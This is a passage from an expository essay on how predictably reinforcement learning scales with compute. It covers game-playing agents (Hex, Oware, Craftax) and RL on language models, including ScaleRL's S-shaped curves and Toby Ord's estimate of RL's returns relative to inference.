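The exponents for optimal model size were about 0.40 to 0.65 for three Procgen games, 0.76 for one-against-one Dota 2, and 0.66 to 0.80 for a task in which the agent labels handwritten digits. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues estimated 0.73 and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 0.50. Hilton and colleagues thought careful measurement might bring every exponent to about 0.5, but considered their own results inconclusive. They took measurements partway through long runs instead of training a separate model for each compute budget. They also picked three Procgen games with less noisy learning curves than the others, and used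 only one seed for Dota 2.

Intrinsic performance cannot by itself forecast a score. Suppose a lab has spent up to 10¹⁶ FLOP and its best agent averages 20 points. The best agent trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP will have an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁷ whether it averages 21 points or 40. The lab can convert compute to points only over the range covered by its completed runs. The formula can still predict how many fewer steps a larger network would need to reach a score the lab has already seen. On hard StarPilot, it implies that an infinitely wide network would match the largest tested network in about half as many steps.

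Some games have a measure that changes smoothly without this device. In CoinRun, the ratio of failures to successes followed a power law, with exponents of about 0.40 and 0.48 for the two difficulty settings. At that rate, ten times the compute would take an agent from failing on 10% of levels to failing on about 4%. In Dota 2, the skill rating followed a smooth trend until the strongest agents fell below it. Hilton and colleagues suspected a ceiling, but two formulas that allowed for one gave different estimates of it, 35 and 54 rating points. On the original trend, going from the lower estimate to the higher would take about 3,000 times as much compute.

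The constants also differed between tasks. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task to use compute efficiently, whereas earlier work on generative models found a gap of about 20-fold between small images and text. Longer delays between actions and rewards may explain part of this difference. In the digit task, Hilton and colleagues varied how far into the future the algorithm counted rewards when crediting an action. The training needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a constant plus an amount proportional to that distance. A long task may therefore follow the same kind of law as a short one but require far more training, and a lab would not know how much more until it had run experiments on the task.

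### Hex and the Elo rating

In a game between two players, the chance of winning is a natural measure of skill. The Elo system turns it into a number. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91%.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used this rating to study Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before each turn. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models and had each one play 1,024 games against every other.

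On every board, the best rating for a given amount of compute stayed flat at the level of random play, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play. In the linear range, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo, enough to win 95% of games against the weaker agent. Jones summarizes this with the rule of thumb that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three.

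Jones also accurately predicted the curves for larger boards from curves fitted only to smaller ones, and the error shrank exponentially as Jones added more board sizes to the fit. This method extrapolates to harder tasks as well as to more compute, which Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas do not do. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about 7, and the compute needed to improve on random play at all by about 4. Perfect play on a 9 × 9 board therefore takes about 118,000 times as much compute as on a 3 × 3 board.

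However, a lab that studied only the 9 × 9 board and stopped before performance began to climb would have concluded that more compute did not help. Jones could tell where the climb should begin because the same game can be played on smaller boards, but few tasks can be scaled down so neatly.

### Other board games, and two that broke the pattern

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago, with six seeds per configuration. They showed that when Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, playing strength follows a power law in compute. This is because Elo is 400 times the logarithm of strength, defined so that a player twice as strong as an opponent wins two games in three. In both games, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55. When the agents had ample compute, strength also grew as a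 power of the number of parameters, with exponents of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago.

The table converts their exponents and Jones's slope into expected results. The row for random draws refers to a toy game that Jones describes, in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins.

| Game | Elo gained from ten times the compute | Wins against an agent with half the compute | Wins against an agent with a tenth of the compute |
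|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Random draws | 400 | 67% | 91% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Oware | 148 | 56% | 70% |

Jones's two-in-three rule matches the random draws exactly, and Hex slightly exceeds it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses 400 Elo as a yardstick because an agent gains that much by making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best. By that standard, training did better than repeated guessing on Hex and worse on the other games. Neumann and Gros could not explain why Hex was so different from Connect Four, but they suggest that the cause may be the type of game or Jones's choice to make networks deeper as well as wider.

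In these games, strength scaled more smoothly than loss. Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four agents on positions with known correct answers. The agents' error in judging who would win hardly changed with network size, and even rose for the larger networks, although these networks played better. In language models, by contrast, loss falls smoothly while scores on particular tasks can jump.

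They also extended the law to the networks that DeepMind had trained for Go, chess and shogi. If it applied there, those networks were up to 100 times too small for their compute. This estimate is very uncertain because the games and network designs were different. Still, scaling laws are meant to help researchers choose a network's size, and DeepMind did not have this one when it trained AlphaZero.

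Ratings in Oware, a game of capturing seeds, at first followed the pattern and rose with network size, but the largest networks played worse than smaller ones. Two years later, Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same reversal in Checkers. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since agents with other settings achieved higher ratings.

In 2022, Neumann and Gros blamed the reversal on the way the program represented the Oware board. They later traced it to the rules of Oware and Checkers. Players of both games remove pieces until few are left, so many different games end in the same nearly empty positions. These positions become some of the most common in the training data. The larger Oware networks predicted the outcome of such endings better and the outcome of openings worse. The largest network at first improved on openings and later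 lost some of that knowledge. This weakens play, since a short search can solve an ending while a poor opening can lose the game. The evidence is clearer for Oware than for Checkers, and the mechanism behind the forgetting remains a hypothesis.

Performance improved regularly with size among the smaller Oware networks, then declined among the larger ones. A lab that had fitted a line to the smaller networks would have forecast steady gains and had no warning of the reversal.

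### Algorithms that learn from their own estimates

AlphaZero learns from the results of finished games, while value-based methods, such as the one in DeepMind's early Atari agent, learn partly from their own estimates of future reward. Value-based methods had a reputation for scaling badly. *Stop Regressing* (2024) notes that simply making the network larger could lower performance.

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, tested three value-based algorithms on 12 simulated control tasks. Like the Atari agent, these algorithms can train on stored experience repeatedly. The number of updates per new step of experience, written σ, sets the balance between data and compute. With more updates, an agent needs less new experience but more computation. The experience D needed to reach a chosen return followed

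D = D_min + (b / σ)^a

where a and b are fitted constants and D_min is the least experience that will do, however often the algorithm reuses it. The required compute then follows from the network size, the batch size and the number of updates.

When an algorithm reuses its experience more often, it overfits more easily and can lose the ability to learn new targets. Smaller batches counteract the overfitting, and a lower learning rate helps preserve the ability to learn. Rybkin and colleagues found that the best batch size and learning rate each fall as a power law in σ. Using these rules, they correctly predicted from small-budget experiments how to divide the two largest budgets, which they had left out of the fit, between data and compute.

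Rybkin and colleagues extrapolated by budget because return "can be arbitrary and non-smooth". A developer can therefore use the formulas to estimate how to allocate a larger budget well, or how much compute would replace some of the data needed for a known return, but not to predict the return from the larger budget. They also note that their networks were fairly small and that future work should cover several more orders of magnitude of compute.

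Their study kept network size fixed, but Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*. They found that large batches made small networks worse at estimating rewards on unseen experience, while large networks could use much larger batches without this problem. They traced the problem mostly to the targets that small networks produced, by training separate networks only to copy the main network's targets. Even a large copying network made poor estimates on new experience when the main network was small, whereas smaller copying networks did well when the main network was large.

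This helps explain the older reputation of value-based methods. A batch size that suits one network can be wrong for another, so an experiment that changes only the network size may show no gain, or a loss, when adjusting the batch size as well would have shown an improvement. Poorly adjusted settings can hide the benefit of scale altogether in value-based RL, whereas in the early language scaling laws they mainly changed the recommended model size.

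### The 2026 tests at ten and a hundred times the compute

Most of these studies described runs that had already finished. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most complete test so far of whether RL scaling laws can predict larger runs. They used StarPilot and Craftax, an exploration game in which the agent gathers materials, fights enemies and descends through levels. A program generates new levels for both games. They trained the agents with A2C, an algorithm in which the network chooses actions and estimates future reward.

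At each compute budget, the researchers first tested all 196 combinations of 7 learning rates, 7 batch sizes and 4 network sizes. Chance can easily make the wrong combination look best, so they repeatedly resampled the seeds and recorded which combination performed best each time. They then fitted power laws to all of these best combinations. Laws fitted on runs of up to 10¹⁶ FLOP predicted settings for 10¹⁷ FLOP that performed nearly as well as the best settings from a full search. The returns were 32.0 versus 32.3 in StarPilot and 63.5 versus 64.8 in Craftax.

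Next they trained networks of various sizes on compute budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and predicted the best size for 10¹⁸ FLOP. The prediction was 3% too high in Craftax and 31% too high in StarPilot. The StarPilot error lowered performance by only 8 Elo because, as in language modelling, performance changes little near the best size.

To rate agents in single-player games, Zheng and colleagues set aside 1,024 levels and treated each as a match between two agents. The agent with the higher return won, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They converted the results into Elo ratings, with random play set at zero. Because the margin of victory does not count, a sudden jump in points no longer produces a jump in the rating.

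The fitted laws added 241 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. A similar line fitted to mean return extrapolated poorly in StarPilot, and in Craftax it did not even fit the smaller runs. These are the Elo forecasts, all from runs of at most 10¹⁷ FLOP:

| Game | Compute | Predicted Elo | Measured Elo | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 | +5.8 points |
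| Craftax | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 | −6.4 points |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 | +11.3 points |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 | +11.4 points |

An error of +11.3 points means that an agent with the predicted rating would outscore the real one on 61.3% of levels, compared with 50% for a perfect forecast. Zheng and colleagues call this strong predictive performance, which is a fair description by the standards of RL. The errors look larger when converted into compute. An overestimate of 80 Elo equals the gain from slightly more than doubling the compute, so the largest agents performed about as well as the law predicts for agents with half their compute.

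Both forecasts at 10¹⁹ FLOP were too high, which could mean that the lines are starting to bend. In Craftax, the rating of the agent with the recommended size rose from 2,063 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 2,186 at 10¹⁹, a gain of 123 where the law predicts 224. But Zheng and colleagues trained only one size of network at the largest budget, with extrapolated settings, so a better choice of size or settings might have reduced the shortfall. The forecast also combines errors in the law itself with errors in the settings it recommends.

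The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark, against a previous published best of 20.6%. It trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent, so much of the improvement came from using more data. Zheng and colleagues were trying to use compute efficiently and did not try to save data. The result is still useful because they used a fairly simple algorithm and settings chosen from small runs. The scaling law forecast the agent's Elo but could not have been used to predict its benchmark score.

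### A smaller network that overtook a larger one

The Craftax results were less regular at small scale. Zheng and colleagues compared two networks at several budgets between 3 × 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ FLOP. The larger network was better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger again at 10¹⁵. Because of this reversal, Zheng and colleagues left the 10¹⁴ budget out of the Craftax fit for the settings.

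Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the agents were switching from one skill to another. On most levels of Craftax, the player must defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next level. On the first level the door is always open, but it lies inside a mountain and is hard to reach. Fighting is easier to learn, so the agents learned it first. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP they began to reach the door, which earns more reward, and stopped fighting on the way. An agent that replaces one skill with another does not need a larger network to hold both, and the smaller network could also train on more frames with the same compute. The success rates for fighting and for entering the dungeon fit this explanation.

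The pattern resembles ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues say in *Ray Interference* (2019) that this happens only when skills compete for the same parameters and the agent learns more from the things it already does well.

Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. The network shares one parameter between the situations, so an update that helps in one can do harm in the other. Let J₁ and J₂ be the chances of choosing correctly in each situation, and let a₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and a₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). Under a standard RL method, the chances change at the rates

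J₁: 2a₁² − a₁a₂

J₂: 2a₂² − a₁a₂

Suppose the agent chooses the correct action 30% of the time in one situation and 10% in the other. The rates are then +0.069 and −0.003, so the stronger skill improves while the weaker one gets slightly worse. When the stronger skill is almost perfect, its updates shrink and the weaker one can start to recover. By then the agent rarely chooses the correct action in the weaker skill's situation, so it rarely receives the reward there and improves very slowly. This period appears as a plateau on a chart of total reward.

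If a teacher supplies the correct action, as the text does in pretraining, the same network with the same starting chances improves on the two skills at rates of 0.105 and 0.099. The skills still compete, but the weaker one gets a strong signal because the training data does not depend on what the network already does. Schaul and colleagues proved that this version has no plateaus. When they ran the RL version with eight competing skills, most of the learning curves looked like staircases, and each step took exponentially longer than the one before.

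A learning curve that rises in steps is very hard to extrapolate, since small runs that end on one step contain little information about the next. But Schaul and colleagues stress that many complex RL tasks show no visible plateaus. Random exploration, separate networks for separate skills and other common techniques can weaken the effect. Adding up many small skills might also hide the steps, although the paper does not establish this.

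Zheng and colleagues therefore doubt that scaling laws exist for every RL environment. The reversal in Craftax depended on where the designers put a door and how much reward lay behind it. Another game could have a similar reversal at any scale, including just above the largest run used in a fit. A different algorithm might also respond differently to the same game. An irregularity at one scale can ruin a forecast, as in Oware, but it does not always do so, since their overall trend worked well despite the reversal.

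### What a lab could have forecast, and when

These studies support smoothness more strongly than the other four meanings of "predictable". In games where scores improved irregularly, Elo or intrinsic performance improved regularly across most of the tested range. Jagged return curves in those games are therefore weak evidence that the learning itself was irregular.

RL results can be extrapolated, but over a much shorter range than in pretraining. Zheng and colleagues predicted runs with 100 times the compute of those used in the fit, while OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 covered a factor of at least 10,000. The largest runs by Zheng and colleagues used 10¹⁹ FLOP each, about 1/6,700 of the compute used for OpenAI Five. Nobody has shown that the same laws would hold at OpenAI Five's scale.

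Reproducibility improved only for averages across seeds. Zheng and colleagues ran ten seeds even at the largest budget, and their forecast does not estimate how far a single run might fall from the average. Neumann and Gros found almost the same exponent for the average over six seeds as for the best agents, which is some reassurance, though their board games were small.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. Jones predicted performance on large Hex boards from results on small ones, and Connect Four and Pentago had almost identical exponents despite very different rules. But the exponent for optimal network size varied even within one game, StarPilot. Hilton and colleagues found 0.54 and 0.65 at the two difficulty settings, and Zheng and colleagues found 0.44 with a different algorithm and definition of size.

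Changing the measure can also make a forecast less relevant. In Go or Dota 2, winning is the goal, so Elo measures roughly what the lab wants. For a robot that sorts parcels, a forecast that the next version will outperform the current one on 78% of shifts doesn't show how many more parcels it will sort. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit for tasks where the size of the reward matters. A company deciding whether to pay for a larger run usually needs to know that size.

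Most of these results came too late to affect the turn to language models. Kaplan's laws and GPT-3 both appeared in 2020. Jones published in 2021 and mentioned Hilton and colleagues' work as forthcoming, but that work did not appear until 2023. The main results for value-based methods are from 2025, as is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which proposed curves for RL on language models. Zheng and colleagues' tests followed in 2026.

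The difficulty of the problem only partly explains the delay. Jones trained all the Hex agents in about 500 hours of processor time on consumer graphics cards, using an algorithm already more than three years old. A large lab could have run the same study before 2020. RL on some games was therefore more predictable than it seemed at the time, but in 2020 a lab choosing between a larger language model and a larger game-playing agent had a published scaling formula only for the language model.

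## How predictable reinforcement learning on language models has become

The leading labs now apply RL to language models they have already pretrained, so they no longer have to choose between a larger language model and an agent trained with RL. Whether the old contrast between pretraining and RL survives depends on both how predictable the returns to RL compute are and how large they are. These are easy to confuse, but a lab may be able to forecast that more RL compute will bring very little.

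This kind of training starts with problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program marks them. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The updated model then writes new answers.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Devvrit Khatri and colleagues at Meta and several universities, was the first large systematic study of how reinforcement learning on language models scales. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem and received a reward of +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. Each answer's weight in training was its reward minus the average reward of the 16, apart from some rescaling. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is −0.5, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.5 and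 each wrong one −0.5. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only 15% of its groups of 16 answers will contain both a right and a wrong answer. At a success rate of 50%, practically every group will, and at 99% the share falls back to 15%. Progress on a single problem therefore tends to start slowly, speed up, and slow down again.

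Pretraining removes some of the difficulties that made game-playing agents erratic. The model can already solve some of the problems when RL begins, much as AlphaStar could already play StarCraft after imitating humans. Performance is also simpler to measure than in games, because the share of problems solved runs from 0 to 1 on every problem set.

### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters. After every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 maths problems that they had kept out of training. The pass rate, which is the average share of correct answers, followed

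R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute in GPU-hours, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

The table uses invented values: a start of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.61, an exponent B of 1 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours. The last column gives values from a straight line drawn through the pass rates at 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, with compute on a logarithmic scale.

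| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 2,000 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 4,000 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| 8,000 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| 16,000 | 0.564 | 0.610 |
| 32,000 | 0.586 | 0.678 |
| 100,000 | 0.602 | 0.791 |

The line also matches the curve at 1,000 GPU-hours, because the curve is almost straight near its midpoint. A lab that stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would have three results on a straight line and no sign of a ceiling. If it doubled the compute, the two forecasts would differ by only 1.4 percentage points, which ordinary noise could hide. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the line predicts 0.79, but the true value is 0.60.

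If the lab knew the right curve, it could predict this run's final score almost exactly. It would also know that going from 32,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds less than 2 points, and would probably spend the money on something else.

### The run to 100,000 GPU-hours

For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The later results followed the curve closely. The same method worked on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger Meta model, where a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. These are large amounts of compute for public research. For comparison, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours, on older chips, for the RL that produced its R1-Zero reasoning model.

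The forecasts were easier than they sound, though. According to the fitted constants for the largest run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most 3 percentage points, whatever the starting pass rate, and a forecast of no further change would have been off by no more than that. For Scout, the same calculation leaves at most 6 points to predict.

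Predicting that a curve will flatten is still useful, and another common formula, a power law with a ceiling, failed to do so. When Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The two formulas become practically identical at high compute, so the difference comes from the early part of the run. A power law has no slow start, so fitting it to the early results distorts its estimate of the ceiling.

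Results were also fairly reproducible. Three separate runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of their middle value, and Khatri and colleagues adopted 0.02 as their margin of error. Three runs are too few to reveal a rare failure, but their results varied far less than those of the simulated runners of the 2010s.

### Different ceilings, and runs that collapsed

Khatri and colleagues arrived at ScaleRL, the recipe that scaled so well, after a long search. The many recipes they compared had different performance ceilings.

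Rounding caused one of the largest differences. Labs usually generate answers with one program and train the model with another, and small differences in arithmetic make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. RL uses the ratio of the two probabilities to adjust each update, so it is very sensitive to these mismatches. When Khatri and colleagues switched the last layer of the network to a more precise number format, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing this fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe barely changed the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling, so a lab can't assume that a change will help every recipe as much as it helped one.

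A recipe that leads early may have a lower ceiling. With 768 answers in each update, ScaleRL made half its gain in about 2,500 GPU-hours and had a ceiling of 0.61. With a larger batch, it took about 10,900 GPU-hours to make half its gain, but the ceiling was 0.645. These constants imply that the smaller batch stays ahead until roughly 40,000 to 55,000 GPU-hours, depending on the starting pass rate. A lab that only compared scores at 16,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller batch. Fitting curves to both runs could show that the larger batch has the higher ceiling, if the runs were long enough to estimate the ceilings reliably.

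Some recipes had no usable curve at large scale because training broke down. The baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's after about 6,000. Khatri and colleagues traced many of these failures to answers that grew too long. The program cuts off any answer that reaches the length limit, and the model gets no credit for the unfinished solution. When 10 to 15% of answers were cut off, performance usually fell and did not recover by itself. In ScaleRL runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of answers cut off stayed below 5% for over 90% of training.

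Another algorithm, GSPO, did well in most comparisons but sometimes collapsed partway through a run. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the problem for the small model, but Scout collapsed again after repeated restarts. A forecast from the small model would have helped little with Scout, since it depends on the larger run finishing.

So the curve predicts how a stable recipe will continue to perform, and most of the work went into finding one. Pretraining forecasts also depend on a fixed recipe, but in 2025 pretraining had well-established recipes, whereas Khatri and colleagues described RL for language models as still "more art than science".

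### Straight lines and S-curves in 2026

Several studies from 2026 use a simpler log-linear law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared it with the S-shaped law in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point total compute was almost twice the amount in the fit.

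Within the first 200 steps, the two laws fitted about equally well. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, R² was 0.98 or 0.99 for both laws and both models. After that, the maths-only model's scores kept rising and stayed closer to the straight line. The model that had also trained on code began to level off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. There was only one run of each kind, so it's impossible to say whether the coding problems caused the difference.

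Cheng and colleagues also showed mathematically why both laws should work over a limited range. In their simplified model, RL mostly changes how often the language model picks a strategy that works, such as sorting a list before searching it. The success rate rises along a curve that either formula can approximate closely, and the error shrinks with the square of the range covered. This is a good reason to trust the laws between measured points, but it doesn't support extending them to ten or a hundred times the compute.

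Most of the fitted ceilings from these runs are unreliable. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the maths-only model scored 35% after 200 steps, but the S-shaped law gave it a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the fitting program allowed. For the model trained on maths and code, the ceiling on the same test was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38% when it was measured in training steps. The runs were too short to show where the scores would level off.

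Extrapolation to twice the compute was reliable for maths tests and for the average over several tests, but less reliable for coding and planning. Part of the reason may be that maths made up all or most of the training problems, so training had barely covered the skills the other tests measured. Khatri and colleagues had mainly forecast performance on held-out problems from the same collection as the training set. In some of their runs with small batches, the pass rate on these problems kept rising after scores on outside tests had stopped improving.

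Customers bring problems from outside the training set, so this is the more relevant test. It is also where the choice of base model matters most. Cheng and colleagues used the same maths problems and training method on Google's Gemma-3-12B, with these results in percent:

| Test | Qwen before RL | Qwen after RL | Gemma before RL | Gemma after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
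| AIME 2024 (maths) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling other programs) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

RL raised Qwen's AIME score by 19 points and Gemma's by less than 3. On planning and tool use, the two models moved in opposite directions. A curve fitted to maths scores can't predict side effects like one of Qwen's failures on tool use. Asked for facts about axolotls, the original model wrote one correct call to a search program and stopped. After RL, it wrote the same call, then invented a continuation of the conversation and repeated the call, which made the answer wrong.

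The return on compute also changed with the training data. In log-linear fits to AIME 2024 scores, the maths-only Qwen gains about 4 points for each doubling of compute, while the copy that also trained on 5,000 coding problems gains between 6 and 7. The fits are almost equally good over the first 200 steps, so a more predictable run does not necessarily gain more from extra compute.

Tan and colleagues (2026, as described by Cheng and colleagues) examined how RL on maths problems scales with model size, data and compute together. This is closer to what Hoffmann's equation offers for pretraining than Khatri's curve is, because that curve holds only for one model and one set of training data. They also extrapolated successfully, but again only to held-out problems of the kind the model had trained on.

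### How far the forecasts reach

RL forecasts for language models extrapolate much less far in compute than the best pretraining forecasts. The table compares the compute of the predicted run with the most compute used in the fit.

| Forecast | Quantity predicted | Compute relative to the fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Loss | at least 10,000 times |
| DeepSeek LLM | Loss | up to about 1,000 times |
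| Zheng and colleagues, two games | Elo rating | 100 times |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | Pass rate | 2.8 times |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | Pass rate | 2 times |
| Cheng and colleagues | Test scores | almost 2 times |

These ratios are not perfectly comparable. Loss changes very slowly with compute, while a pass rate can go through most of its range between 1,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours, so doubling the compute can matter more in RL. The ratios also understate how differently the forecasts were made. OpenAI made its GPT-4 forecast from separate small models, whereas Khatri and colleagues fitted the first half of a run to predict the second half. A lab that copies their method has to use half the run's compute before it gets a forecast, and it still doesn't learn how a different seed or a larger model would have done.

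Doubling compute is also a small step by industry standards. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model. On a logarithmic scale, a forecast to twice the compute covers less than a third of that increase.

Pretraining loss may help predict the results of RL further ahead. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), by Shen and colleagues, compared models with different pretraining losses after the same amount of RL compute. Models with lower loss consistently had higher pass rates after RL, and the relationship became more regular with more RL. Loss predicted performance less well before RL, when the models had only learned to imitate example solutions. These results are consistent with the pairs of OpenAI models that had equal loss but unequal ability, because the models in each pair had received different amounts of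 RL.

If the result holds widely, a lab could forecast the loss of a much larger base model and then estimate how well that model would perform after a standard amount of RL. The evidence so far comes from one benchmark of intermediate difficulty, which Shen and colleagues chose so that no model would reach the maximum score. A lab would also have to keep its RL recipe fixed, which few were likely to do while recipes still differed so much in the best performance they could reach.

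### OpenAI's trend and Ord's estimate

OpenAI described RL as scalable before any of these studies appeared. In September 2024, *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 and reported that its performance consistently improved with more RL and more time spent thinking. When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that large-scale RL showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, and that performance was still clearly improving after another tenfold increase in both training compute and thinking.

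This is evidence, from the company with the best data at the time, that returns continued. It is weaker evidence that anyone could forecast them, because the announcement gives no formula, predicted score or compute total. The company was also launching a product, so it had an incentive to describe the trend favourably.

Toby Ord accepts the trend and argues that it is a poor one. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared two charts from the launch of o1. One plots the score on AIME against the compute used for RL, and the other against inference compute, which is the compute the model uses to produce its answers. Both have logarithmic axes. Ord then checked the result against a chart from the launch of o3, which uses another version of AIME:

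| What increased | Score | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 20% to 80% | 100 times | 30 |
| RL, o1 | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 16.5 |
| RL, o1 and o3 | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 15.5 |

On a logarithmic compute axis, scores therefore rise about half as steeply with RL as with inference. The same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute, so matching 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more RL compute. The comparison between models is consistent with this, since o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. Ord found a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 on two other tests.

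The figure of 10,000 is a round number, and small differences in slope change it a lot. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times the compute at 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, and about 7,400 times at 15.5 points.

Ord's comparison with pretraining is shakier because it relies partly on Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, and nobody has tested whether those results carry over to chatbots. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier estimates, one of them from the Hex experiments, suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, Ord concludes that equaling one GPT generation would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Using the ratio of slopes in the o1 charts, 16.5 to 30, instead of one half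 lowers the answer to about 280,000 times. That would still be far out of reach for a lab already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

Ord's and OpenAI's findings are largely compatible. Scores can rise steadily with the logarithm of RL compute, as OpenAI reported, and still rise half as fast as they do with the logarithm of inference compute. Ord also considers RL to have been good value up to late 2025, because labs had started with so little of it that even enormous increases added little to the total cost of training. They disagree about what happens once RL is no longer a small share of that cost.

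### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that using more inference often seems more efficient for tasks a model can already solve that way. Its main objection is that the estimate rests on a handful of points from charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord partly answers this with a later version of the o1 chart, which shows relative compute and confirms the factor of 100. The data are still limited and come from one company, mostly from one maths exam.

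In its reply, Epoch AI also points out that the slope depends on the algorithm. In Khatri's comparison of recipes, ScaleRL rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used. If OpenAI made a similar improvement after o3, RL would have caught up with inference on Ord's own measure. Epoch AI admits that those experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's. ScaleRL's curve also flattens well before 100,000 GPU-hours, so a lab should be careful about extending a steep slope.

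Ord worries that RL helps mainly by letting models write longer chains of reasoning, which customers must pay for at every use. But according to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 could reach that score with 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third. This makes longer reasoning more affordable, but it doesn't change how much a lab gains from ten times more RL.

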